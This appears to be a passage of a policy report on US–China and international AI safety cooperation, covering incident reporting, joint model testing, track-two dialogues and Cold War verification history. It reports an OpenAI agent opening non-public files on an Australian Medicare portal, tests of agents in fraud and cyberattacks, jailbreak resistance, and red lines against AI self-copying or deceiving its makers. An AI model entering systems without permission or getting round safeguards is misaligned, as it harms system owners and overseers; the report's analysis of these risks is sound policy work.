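On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

A rule like the one for outbreaks would have given OpenAI 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 hours to report it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days for most of the incidents it covers. How much either limit would have helped depends on when in August the company learned of the event.

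| | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the company knew | 44 days | 74 days |
| Time from then until it told Australia | 40 days | 10 days |
| Saved by a three-day limit | 37 days | 7 days |
| Saved by a 15-day limit | 25 days | None |

A three-day limit would therefore have saved between one and about five weeks. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that period. If the three-day clock starts only when a company has confirmed an incident, a slow internal investigation can postpone the deadline for weeks.

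Only better detection could have shortened the earlier delay. A developer can log every site and file its agents open and check the log automatically, ideally while the agents are still running. A portal's operator can watch for unusual visits, but it sees only the requests, which may look like anyone else's. The WHO can learn of an outbreak from local news reports because people become visibly ill, but an agent that reads a file may leave no trace that a journalist would notice.

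The delay can matter even if the agent does no damage. If the agent got in through a flaw in the portal, a criminal could use the same flaw until the operator learned about it and fixed it.

### What a reporting rule would have to define

The Medicare case would probably meet a test based on the four questions in the health regulations. It was unusual, and it crossed a border, because an American company's agent entered an Australian system. Two yes answers are enough for an outbreak to meet the existing test, so OpenAI would not have needed to show that anyone was harmed. California's law covers the case less clearly, because it defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe.

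But almost anything an agent does on the internet can cross a border, so the health test might cover thousands of trivial events. Governments could instead list a few types of incident that companies must always report, as the health regulations do for smallpox. The list might include an agent entering a government system without permission, a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and the theft of model weights. Governments would still have to decide whether to include failed attempts. Including them would reveal more about what agents try to do, but might produce more reports than officials could review.

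Governments would also have to agree on what key terms mean. Kimmel warns that "secure and controllable" AI, a phrase Xi used in July, might refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreign threats. A duty to report "loss of control" would be of little use if each government could define the term for itself.

The health regulations place the duty to report on governments, but in the Medicare case only the company knew. A treaty could require the United States to notify Australia, but the American government would first need a law that made OpenAI report to it, and then a deadline for passing the report on. Letting the company notify the affected government directly, as well as its own, would be faster.

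Somebody then has to receive the warning. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it, and the same could be true of many other countries. A central body could warn all of them and notice when several companies report similar behaviour. But it would also hold a valuable collection of unfixed security flaws. American opposition makes such a body unlikely for now. A more modest rule could require notice to the developer's own government and to every country whose systems the agent entered.

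Reporting an incident can expose a company to lawsuits, fines and lost customers, which gives it a reason to look less carefully for incidents. Aviation partly solves this problem. American regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential NASA system, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI rule could similarly reduce penalties for prompt reports while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. Employees need separate protection, because they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. A short deadline will do little to get employees to report if they expect a reprimand like the one the doctor Li Wenliang received in Wuhan.

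### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments can test a model before an incident occurs to learn what it might do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They wanted to compare testing methods so that each government could trust, and perhaps reuse, the others' results.

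In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Two of the largest institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name may have helped keep the United States involved, because it describes technical work that a government can support even if it dislikes talk of AI safety.

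China was not a founding member of the network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and policy groups rather than a single government agency that tests models. The network therefore has no obvious Chinese body to invite, and its members may not want to share unpublished tests with a rival. China favours wider international rules. According to EconoTimes, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

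### What the joint tests found

The network's first three exercises became steadily more ambitious.

| Date | Models | Languages | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in different languages |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Ten | Responses to requests involving privacy, crime, violence and intellectual property, and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards |
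| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Several | Whether agents leaked sensitive information, took part in fraud or could carry out cyberattacks |

Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first exercise as a pilot, mainly to learn how institutes in different countries could run tests together. The second, which Singapore led, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both people and a language model judged whether the answers were acceptable.

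Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated judge's ratings also differed from the human reviewers' ratings, more in some cases than in others, which can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in English and the same number in Telugu. The judge detects 80 of them in English but only 50 in Telugu, and in each language it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe answers. It would report 125 unsafe answers in English and 95 in Telugu, so the model would wrongly appear safer in Telugu.

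Testing agents is harder because they take many steps. An agent that fails to make a fraudulent payment may have refused, or it may have used the payment software incorrectly. If testers record only the outcome, they will mistake incompetence for safety, and the next version of the model may be able to make the payment. The institutes that took part in the third exercise therefore concentrated on problems with the tests instead of ranking the models.

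The number of attempts can also change the result. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. One institute could report 20% and another 89% for the same agent. The 89% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

The British and American institutes got different results when they compared a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with earlier models before its release in October 2024. In the American test, the new model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best earlier model tested. With so few challenges, a difference of one could easily be due to chance. The British institute used a different set of tasks, and the new model solved 36% of the easier ones, compared with 29% for the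 best earlier model tested there.

Governments also test rivals' models without the rival government's involvement. In September 2025, the American centre reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The US Commerce Department presented the report as evidence of American leadership in AI. The weakness may be real, but a Chinese official could reasonably doubt a test that a competitor had designed and publicised. A joint test, with methods agreed in advance, would be harder to dismiss.

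### Why a model is harder to share than a virus

A laboratory that receives a flu sample can grow the virus and test it independently. Outside testers of a closed AI model usually send it questions and see only its answers, because the model stays on the company's computers. The company can also change the model after the test. Even if the company cooperates fully, foreign testers may have trouble confirming that customers use the version they examined.

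Models with open weights are more like viruses in this respect, so the American centre could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help. Open-weight models were also a natural choice for the network's early exercises. But a government that wants a warning before a model is released needs access to it before the public can download it.

Sharing AI test results can also be dangerous. When scientists find that the current vaccine no longer works against a flu strain, publishing the finding helps manufacturers make a better one. But publishing a prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon helps anyone who wants the weapon. Rivals can also learn from a high score which abilities a company has achieved, and a low score can drive customers away.

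Singer therefore wants the United States and China to exchange methods but not the most sensitive details. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. He thinks they should not reveal how they try to extract sensitive data from models, or share specialised biological knowledge that would increase the risk. He also wants companies to help the American government decide what is safe to disclose. Bessent's promise to exchange "best practices" fits this approach.

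Both sides could learn from such an exchange. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's. But if each government keeps its test questions secret, neither can repeat the other's tests. Each would learn how to test its own models better, but not whether the other's models were safe.

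### What benefit sharing would mean

Countries kept supplying flu viruses once they could expect something in return. Countries that contribute to AI testing or report incidents face the same question of what they will gain. Kenya, for example, took part in the multilingual exercise, and Kiswahili speakers can find failures that an English-speaking team would miss. A developer can use those findings to improve its product, but it has no obligation to fix the faults or to offer the improved model in Kenya at an affordable price.

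Under an agreement modelled on the influenza framework, developers would be asked to make such commitments before testing starts. In return for the results, a company might promise to fix serious failures by a set deadline, give the participating institutes early access to its next model, or pay for computers and training in countries that lack them. After an incident like the one in Australia, the affected country could be entitled to the agent's full activity record and to help finding and fixing the weakness.

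AI can also produce a benefit that resembles a vaccine. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software can help the software's maintainers repair it before attackers do. Developers could warn governments early about such flaws, or let them use the model to check the systems of hospitals and power companies. But attackers can exploit a flaw until everyone has installed the repair, so a government might hesitate to tell a rival about it. The easiest flaws to share would be those in software that both countries depend on, once a repair is ready.

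Governments have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Vaccine makers needed its samples, whereas an AI company can hire Kiswahili speakers and test its model itself. Most countries could offer only access to their market, local expertise or evidence from an incident on their territory. The United States and China have more to offer each other, but in 2024 China wanted access to advanced chips in return. Singer thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises. Washington tightened its chip rules again three days before the November talks in Shenzhen.

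## Unofficial talks and joint experiments between rival scientists

The American and Chinese governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for over two years, but scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. Diplomats call this track-two dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different states, often with their governments' knowledge. American and Soviet scientists held such talks during the Cold War and eventually placed instruments near each other's nuclear test sites.

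### How track-two contact is supposed to work

If a diplomat suggests an idea during a negotiation, the other side may treat it as an offer. Experts outside government can explore the same idea without committing anyone. They take promising ideas to officials they know, and both governments can disown any that fail. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in talks with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question.

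*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) bases its advice to organisers on past dialogues, including nuclear ones. It recommends that participants speak for themselves and work together on technical questions instead of negotiating. Organisers should keep who said what confidential and choose a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Experts who use the same words differently can write a glossary, and writing it may help them cooperate later.

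Guest and colleagues also suggest publishing a joint summary afterwards. American and Chinese developers may each neglect safety because they assume the other will. The summary would show each side that experts in the other country are also worried.

The talks can also do harm. Participants might reveal how to build more capable systems or come away more eager to win the AI race, and officials may see them as disloyal for meeting a rival. Guest and colleagues recommend sticking to conceptual questions, inviting people from other countries and avoiding a focus on military uses. These precautions make the talks safer, but they leave out the uses of AI that rival governments fear most.

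### What Pugwash achieved

In 1955, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued since then, and they shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

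In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He offers no evidence for this, and the record is mixed.

At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December, offering President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides could not agree on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 allowed underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither country needed monitoring stations on the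 other's soil. Public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than Pugwash to bring about the treaty.

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced policy on missile defence. In 1964, American scientists argued at a Pugwash meeting in India that building defences against missiles would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants found this strange, since defences could save lives, and the Soviet premier still argued for them in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty limiting them. Soviet scientists who had come to accept the American argument could put it to their own officials. But Soviet leaders also knew that the defences around Moscow were expensive and of doubtful value, and that the United States was building its own.

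### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Scientists contributed more clearly to detecting underground tests, because they could measure whether a method worked. Seismometers pick up nuclear explosions, but also thousands of earthquakes a year. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves outwards in some directions and inwards in others. Scientists can therefore tell the two apart using stations all around an event, unless background noise hides the first movement.

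In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to design a system for monitoring nuclear tests. Their governments had appointed them, so the meeting was official, though it dealt with technical questions. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it could distinguish most earthquakes from underground explosions at strengths equivalent to 5 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15), leaving a few dozen suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit.

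The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, which the United States had conducted in Nevada in 1957. American scientists recorded several more in October 1958 and found the signals weaker than the experts had assumed. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so if an explosion registers 0.4 lower than expected, scientists have to distinguish it from about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as many earthquakes. The Americans concluded that the network would probably be reliable only for explosions above perhaps 20 kilotons.

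When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet officials suspected it was looking for a way out of an agreement. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion as much as 300-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Experts from both sides met again late that year and failed to agree. In 1966 an American test in a salt cavity in Mississippi muffled the explosion about 70-fold, which was less than Latter had calculated but still enough that a 10-kiloton explosion might look like one of 0.14 kilotons. The 1958 experts might have avoided some of the suspicion if they had agreed in advance how to revise their estimate when new data arrived.

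Work resumed on a broader basis in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Governments appointed its members too, but confined them to the technical question of how countries could pool seismic data. In a two-month trial in 1984, stations in 37 countries used a network built for weather data to send short reports of the arrival times and strength of signals. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which let analysts in other countries check the measurements. A third trial, from 1995, tested continuous monitoring with a single data centre near Washington.

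### Instruments at each other's test sites

The data exchange relied on stations that each country ran itself. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. The American government was not a party to the agreement. That July, American seismologists started recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

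The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests, so at first the stations recorded background noise and earthquakes. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The Americans learned more from the 10- to 20-tonne chemical explosions that Soviet scientists set off for them that September. The ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, which suggested that nearby stations could detect very small nuclear tests. The project also disproved the common assumption that Moscow would never allow foreign monitoring equipment on its territory.

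The two governments still disagreed about how large Soviet explosions were. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. The old, hard rock under Semipalatinsk transmits seismic waves better than the hotter rock under Nevada. Seismologists later fitted these formulas, in which *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the size of the explosion in kilotons:

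- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would estimate about 465 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at about three times the limit. American officials corrected for the difference in rock, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

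In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other measure one of its explosions at close range. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in September. The American team lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments timed how fast the cable shortened, a rate that depends on the size of the explosion. Both countries also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers, so they could compare the seismic estimates with a direct measurement. The results supported the seismologists who had argued that Soviet tests were within the limit.

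| Step | What scientists measured or tried out | Obstacle it helped to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | How many stations a test ban would need | No common plan for monitoring |
| Data trials, from 1984 | Whether many countries could pool their seismic data | No working international network |
| Unofficial stations, 1986–87 | Noise and wave transmission near the test sites | Soviet refusal to admit foreign instruments |
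| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The size of one explosion in each country | Disputed estimates of Soviet tests |

### Why a test ban still had to wait

The 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990, after the two governments had added rules for measuring large tests on site. A ban on all tests took longer because the American government did not want one. The Reagan administration held that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and better seismometers could not resolve that objection, though they could address the concern that Moscow might cheat.

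The Soviet Union's collapse removed much of the reason for developing new warheads. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and negotiations on a full ban began in 1994. Diplomats could then use the network that the Group of Scientific Experts had spent 18 years developing. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

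### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI scientists have deliberately followed the Cold War example. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers from China, North America and Europe. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum organises the series. Its leader, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the 2023 advice to organisers.

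| Place | Date | What the signatories recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines" that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and independent research |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Stricter safety checks and verifiable red lines, because of evidence that AI can deceive its makers |
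| London | April 2026 | Joint efforts to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reports the limits proposed in Beijing. Under these limits, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They also should not deceive their creators about whether they might cross one of these lines.

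In Venice, the scientists discussed how governments could enforce such limits. Developers would have to make a detailed case that a system was safe, and independent auditors would check it. The signatories also proposed research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, but no fund close to that size exists.

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, focused on terrorists, criminals and others acting without a government's authority. The signatories warned that within a year even attackers with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Washington and Beijing can both oppose such attackers without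 accusing each other, so they may find this easier to discuss than limits on their own most powerful systems.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

A separate series of talks deals mainly with national security. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held it since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams met in other countries, and online during the pandemic.

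Early on, participants found that without common definitions they could not precisely understand each other's positions (Brookings, 2025). They published their first glossary in August 2024. Brookings (2024) describes it as two parallel glossaries, in which American and Chinese experts each define the same terms, although people often call it a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose was both to agree on definitions and to find out why the two sides defined things differently.

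Parallel definitions would help a government that received a warning about "loss of control" understand what the other side meant. But the two sides are defining terms much more slowly than AI developers coin them. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). They had added only one more by January 2026.

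### Talks that outlasted the official ones

Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Chinese side, writes that these exchanges "continued quietly" as relations worsened, and the meeting dates support this account. In May 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a track-two meeting in Thailand days after the official talks in Geneva. The Munich round and the IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London all took place after Trump returned to office. In September 2026, Xiao noted in *Foreign Policy* that the two governments had still not held another formal AI dialogue.

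China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the blog's annual essay contest, goes further, claiming that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" during this period. The calendar of these dialogues does not show that, as IDAIS met twice in 2024, once in 2025 and once in the first half of 2026.

Experts also met unofficially shortly before both summits of 2026. About two weeks before Trump and Xi met in May, three Americans travelled to China to discuss the risk of people losing control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) concluded from the trip that there was a basis for structured talks. Before the September summit, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with Americans, according to a *Financial Times* report published in Arabic by Al Bayan. Participants on both sides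 feared that extremely powerful systems might escape control.

That agreement did not extend to who should be ahead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading American laboratories to slow down, but wanted to keep America ahead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Xiao told the newspaper that Chinese safety experts were disappointed and that there seemed to be less room for cooperation than they had expected.

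### Whether governments listened

Brookings credits its dialogue with agreement on the importance of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Xi and Biden endorsed that principle in November 2024. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the United States had already made the same commitment publicly in 2022. The dialogue might have helped persuade Chinese officials, though nobody has shown that it did. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, now suggests extending the principle to other strategic weapons. The two countries would first have to agree which weapons to include, so he wants track-two participants to start on that question.

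IDAIS scientists have reached officials, at least in China. After the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during his 2025 visit to Shanghai. But expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and neither account identifies a policy that changed as a result. IDAIS mentions no comparable session with serving American officials for its first four meetings.

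The dialogues' ideas may spread more through the participants than through the statements. Bengio, who has signed every IDAIS statement, also leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, whose work governments receive directly. It would be hard to prove that he took a particular idea from the dialogues to the report or the panel, since he could have reached the same view anyway.

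The essay in China Focus argues that the Americans in these talks have little connection to the people who shape Washington's AI policy. Foundations that care about AI safety fund the talks, while congressional committees listen more to think tanks concerned with competition against China. The essay proposes appointing people to connect the talks with each country's standards bodies, so that a definition from the glossary might be adopted in an official standard. Its adoption would also be clear evidence that the talks had influence, as Khrushchev's offer of black boxes was in 1962.

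### Who attends, and for whom they speak

Most participants in track-two talks on AI have been foreign policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry, according to China-US Focus. This criticism fits the Brookings–Tsinghua series better than the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants are mostly computer scientists. However, the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements included employees of Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developers Zhipu and StepFun, but nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. Six people signed all four statements. Repeated meetings build trust, but people who already mostly agree can reach consensus without persuading anyone outside the group.

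Gardels argues that the scientists have authority because they know the technology from the inside and, unlike the companies racing to profit from it, are disinterested. This is only partly true, because some signatories run or advise AI companies.

Another criticism is that Chinese participants may be repeating their government's position. China Focus points out that Western researchers often cannot tell whether a Chinese colleague's view is independent. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. Guest and colleagues expected this and did not think it a reason to exclude anyone. They note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

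Such ties can even be useful. Evgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who arranged the 1986 seismic stations, also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, and a scientist without his access would have struggled to get foreign instruments into Kazakhstan. Americans sometimes speak for their country too. Kelly and colleagues travelled to China as private researchers but write that they "made the American case".

Edelman says the talks are meant to supply ideas that governments can take or leave, in response to complaints that they change nothing. His Brookings colleague Ryan Hass says that several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one makes sudden progress. Both points are reasonable, but supporters could also use them to defend a dialogue that never achieved anything.

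A joint experiment is easier to judge than talks. Once American seismometers were running in Kazakhstan, Americans could learn something from the recordings even if they distrusted every Soviet delegate. The AI dialogues have mostly produced statements and definitions, but the signatories in Venice asked for scientists from different countries to develop and test verification methods together, which would give each government results it could check for itself.

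## Which AI safety research rival states can share

The scientists who met in Venice proposed joint work on verification. Bucknall and colleagues also favoured it in 2025, after asking what a government could lose by working with a rival. They considered only technical research, such as computer science and engineering, and judged how much four kinds of work would expose a country to four risks.

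### Four risks and four kinds of research

A government might fear that joint safety research will:

- make AI more capable everywhere, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful
- help the rival in particular, by giving it knowledge or computing power that it lacked
- expose other secrets, for example if a study of AI cyberattacks requires each country to explain how its power grid works
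- give the partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries will use

A country that leads in AI would worry most about helping its rival catch up. But it might also dislike an advance that helped both countries equally, if it could have kept that advance to itself.

Of the four kinds of research, verification develops ways to check claims about, for example, how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves.

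| Research area | Advances capabilities for all | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

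The ratings are the authors' judgments. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, and no author lists a Chinese employer. Security officials in Washington or Beijing might give different ratings.

Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Suppose that agreeing on the definition of an incident brings each country a benefit of 2 at a risk of 1, while testing models together for biological dangers brings a benefit of 10 at a risk of 4. A government that looked only at the risks would choose the definition, even though the joint tests would leave each country better off by 6 instead of 1.

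### Why checking a claim is safer than testing a model

Verification checks a claim that one side has already made, whereas an evaluation may discover something new. If a company names the data it used to train a model, for example, a verifier only has to check that claim. An evaluator might instead try to find out what the data was, and could learn things the company wanted to keep secret.

Rivals can also agree in advance on how much a verifier may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which could show large military equipment but not fine detail. Something similar might work for computing power. Suppose a company says that it trained a model in 90 days with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, using a data centre with 10,000 chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million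 seconds, so the chips could have performed at most 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵, operations. Inspectors could confirm the claim by counting the chips and checking their type, without seeing the model. They would still need some way to rule out a second data centre.

Verification carries some risk because inspectors might notice how a data centre protects itself, and designing tamper-resistant chips could require detailed knowledge of existing ones. A partner might also build in a flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

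Doing verification research together is easier than using the results. Two countries could develop a method for counting chips and then refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. A low risk rating for this research therefore does not mean that China would accept inspections, and Kimmel thinks China is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs.

Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments that year. Governments could compare the two without seeing anyone's models. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights while each developer kept its own security measures secret.

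The main danger with protocols is that governments could use them to favour their own companies. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used this to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after Chinese firms pushed those standards through an international body for their own benefit. They consider such cases exceptional, but a government might still try to write an AI safety standard that its own companies already meet and its rival's do not.

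Evaluations are riskier to share because testers have to draw out a model's full capabilities to learn how much harm it could do. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. Anyone who shares a technique like that also shows a rival how to make its models more capable. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons carry a further risk, because the experts who write them have to know what would help an attacker.

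Shared computers have a similar problem, since a partner could use them to train a dangerous model. But some infrastructure isn't sensitive. Britain and Singapore have both published general software for running tests, which other countries can use without revealing anything about their models.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Capability spillover occurs when AI safety research makes AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's opinions of its answers.

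A language model that has learned only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. To correct this, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If answer A scores *r*ₐ and answer B scores *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person would prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and two points 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

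Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced a version of this method in 2017, partly as safety research, because it let people teach an AI system goals they could not easily write as rules. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks that required relying on a supplied text, the trained models also invented information about half as often. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

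RLHF therefore made models better behaved and turned them into a product that millions of people wanted. A government could not easily have shared the first benefit with a rival while keeping the second to itself. In 2023, researchers in Beijing published a variant in which people rate an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which gives developers more control over the balance between the two. But the training procedure is much the same for both, so anyone who learns it for safety can also use it to make a model more helpful.

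Other methods have much less spillover. Counting a data centre's chips or agreeing on when a company must report an incident does not make any model more capable. Spillover is most likely with methods that change how a model behaves, and these are often the methods that would do most to make a rival's models safe.

### The nuclear locks that Washington described to Moscow

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which guard against unauthorised use, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States shared the basic designs of the early links with the Soviet Union. These were little more than combination locks, so Soviet engineers could build their own from a description.

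Later permissive action links were harder to share. Engineers built them deeper into the warhead and designed some to disable it after too many wrong codes, so a full explanation would have revealed more about the weapon. China reportedly asked for American help with such locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared exposing warhead designs.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that what the two sides could share depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much they trusted each other. A description may be enough to share a simple device, but sharing a complex one requires engineers to work closely together. That exposes sensitive information, so the two sides need a good deal of trust.

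That trust is hard to maintain. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science and was eager to learn, while the United States was eager to resume working with Chinese scientists. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. But NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

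Ding's distinction suggests a rough way to sort AI safety methods.

| Method | Would a description be enough? | What else a partner might need |
|---|---|---|
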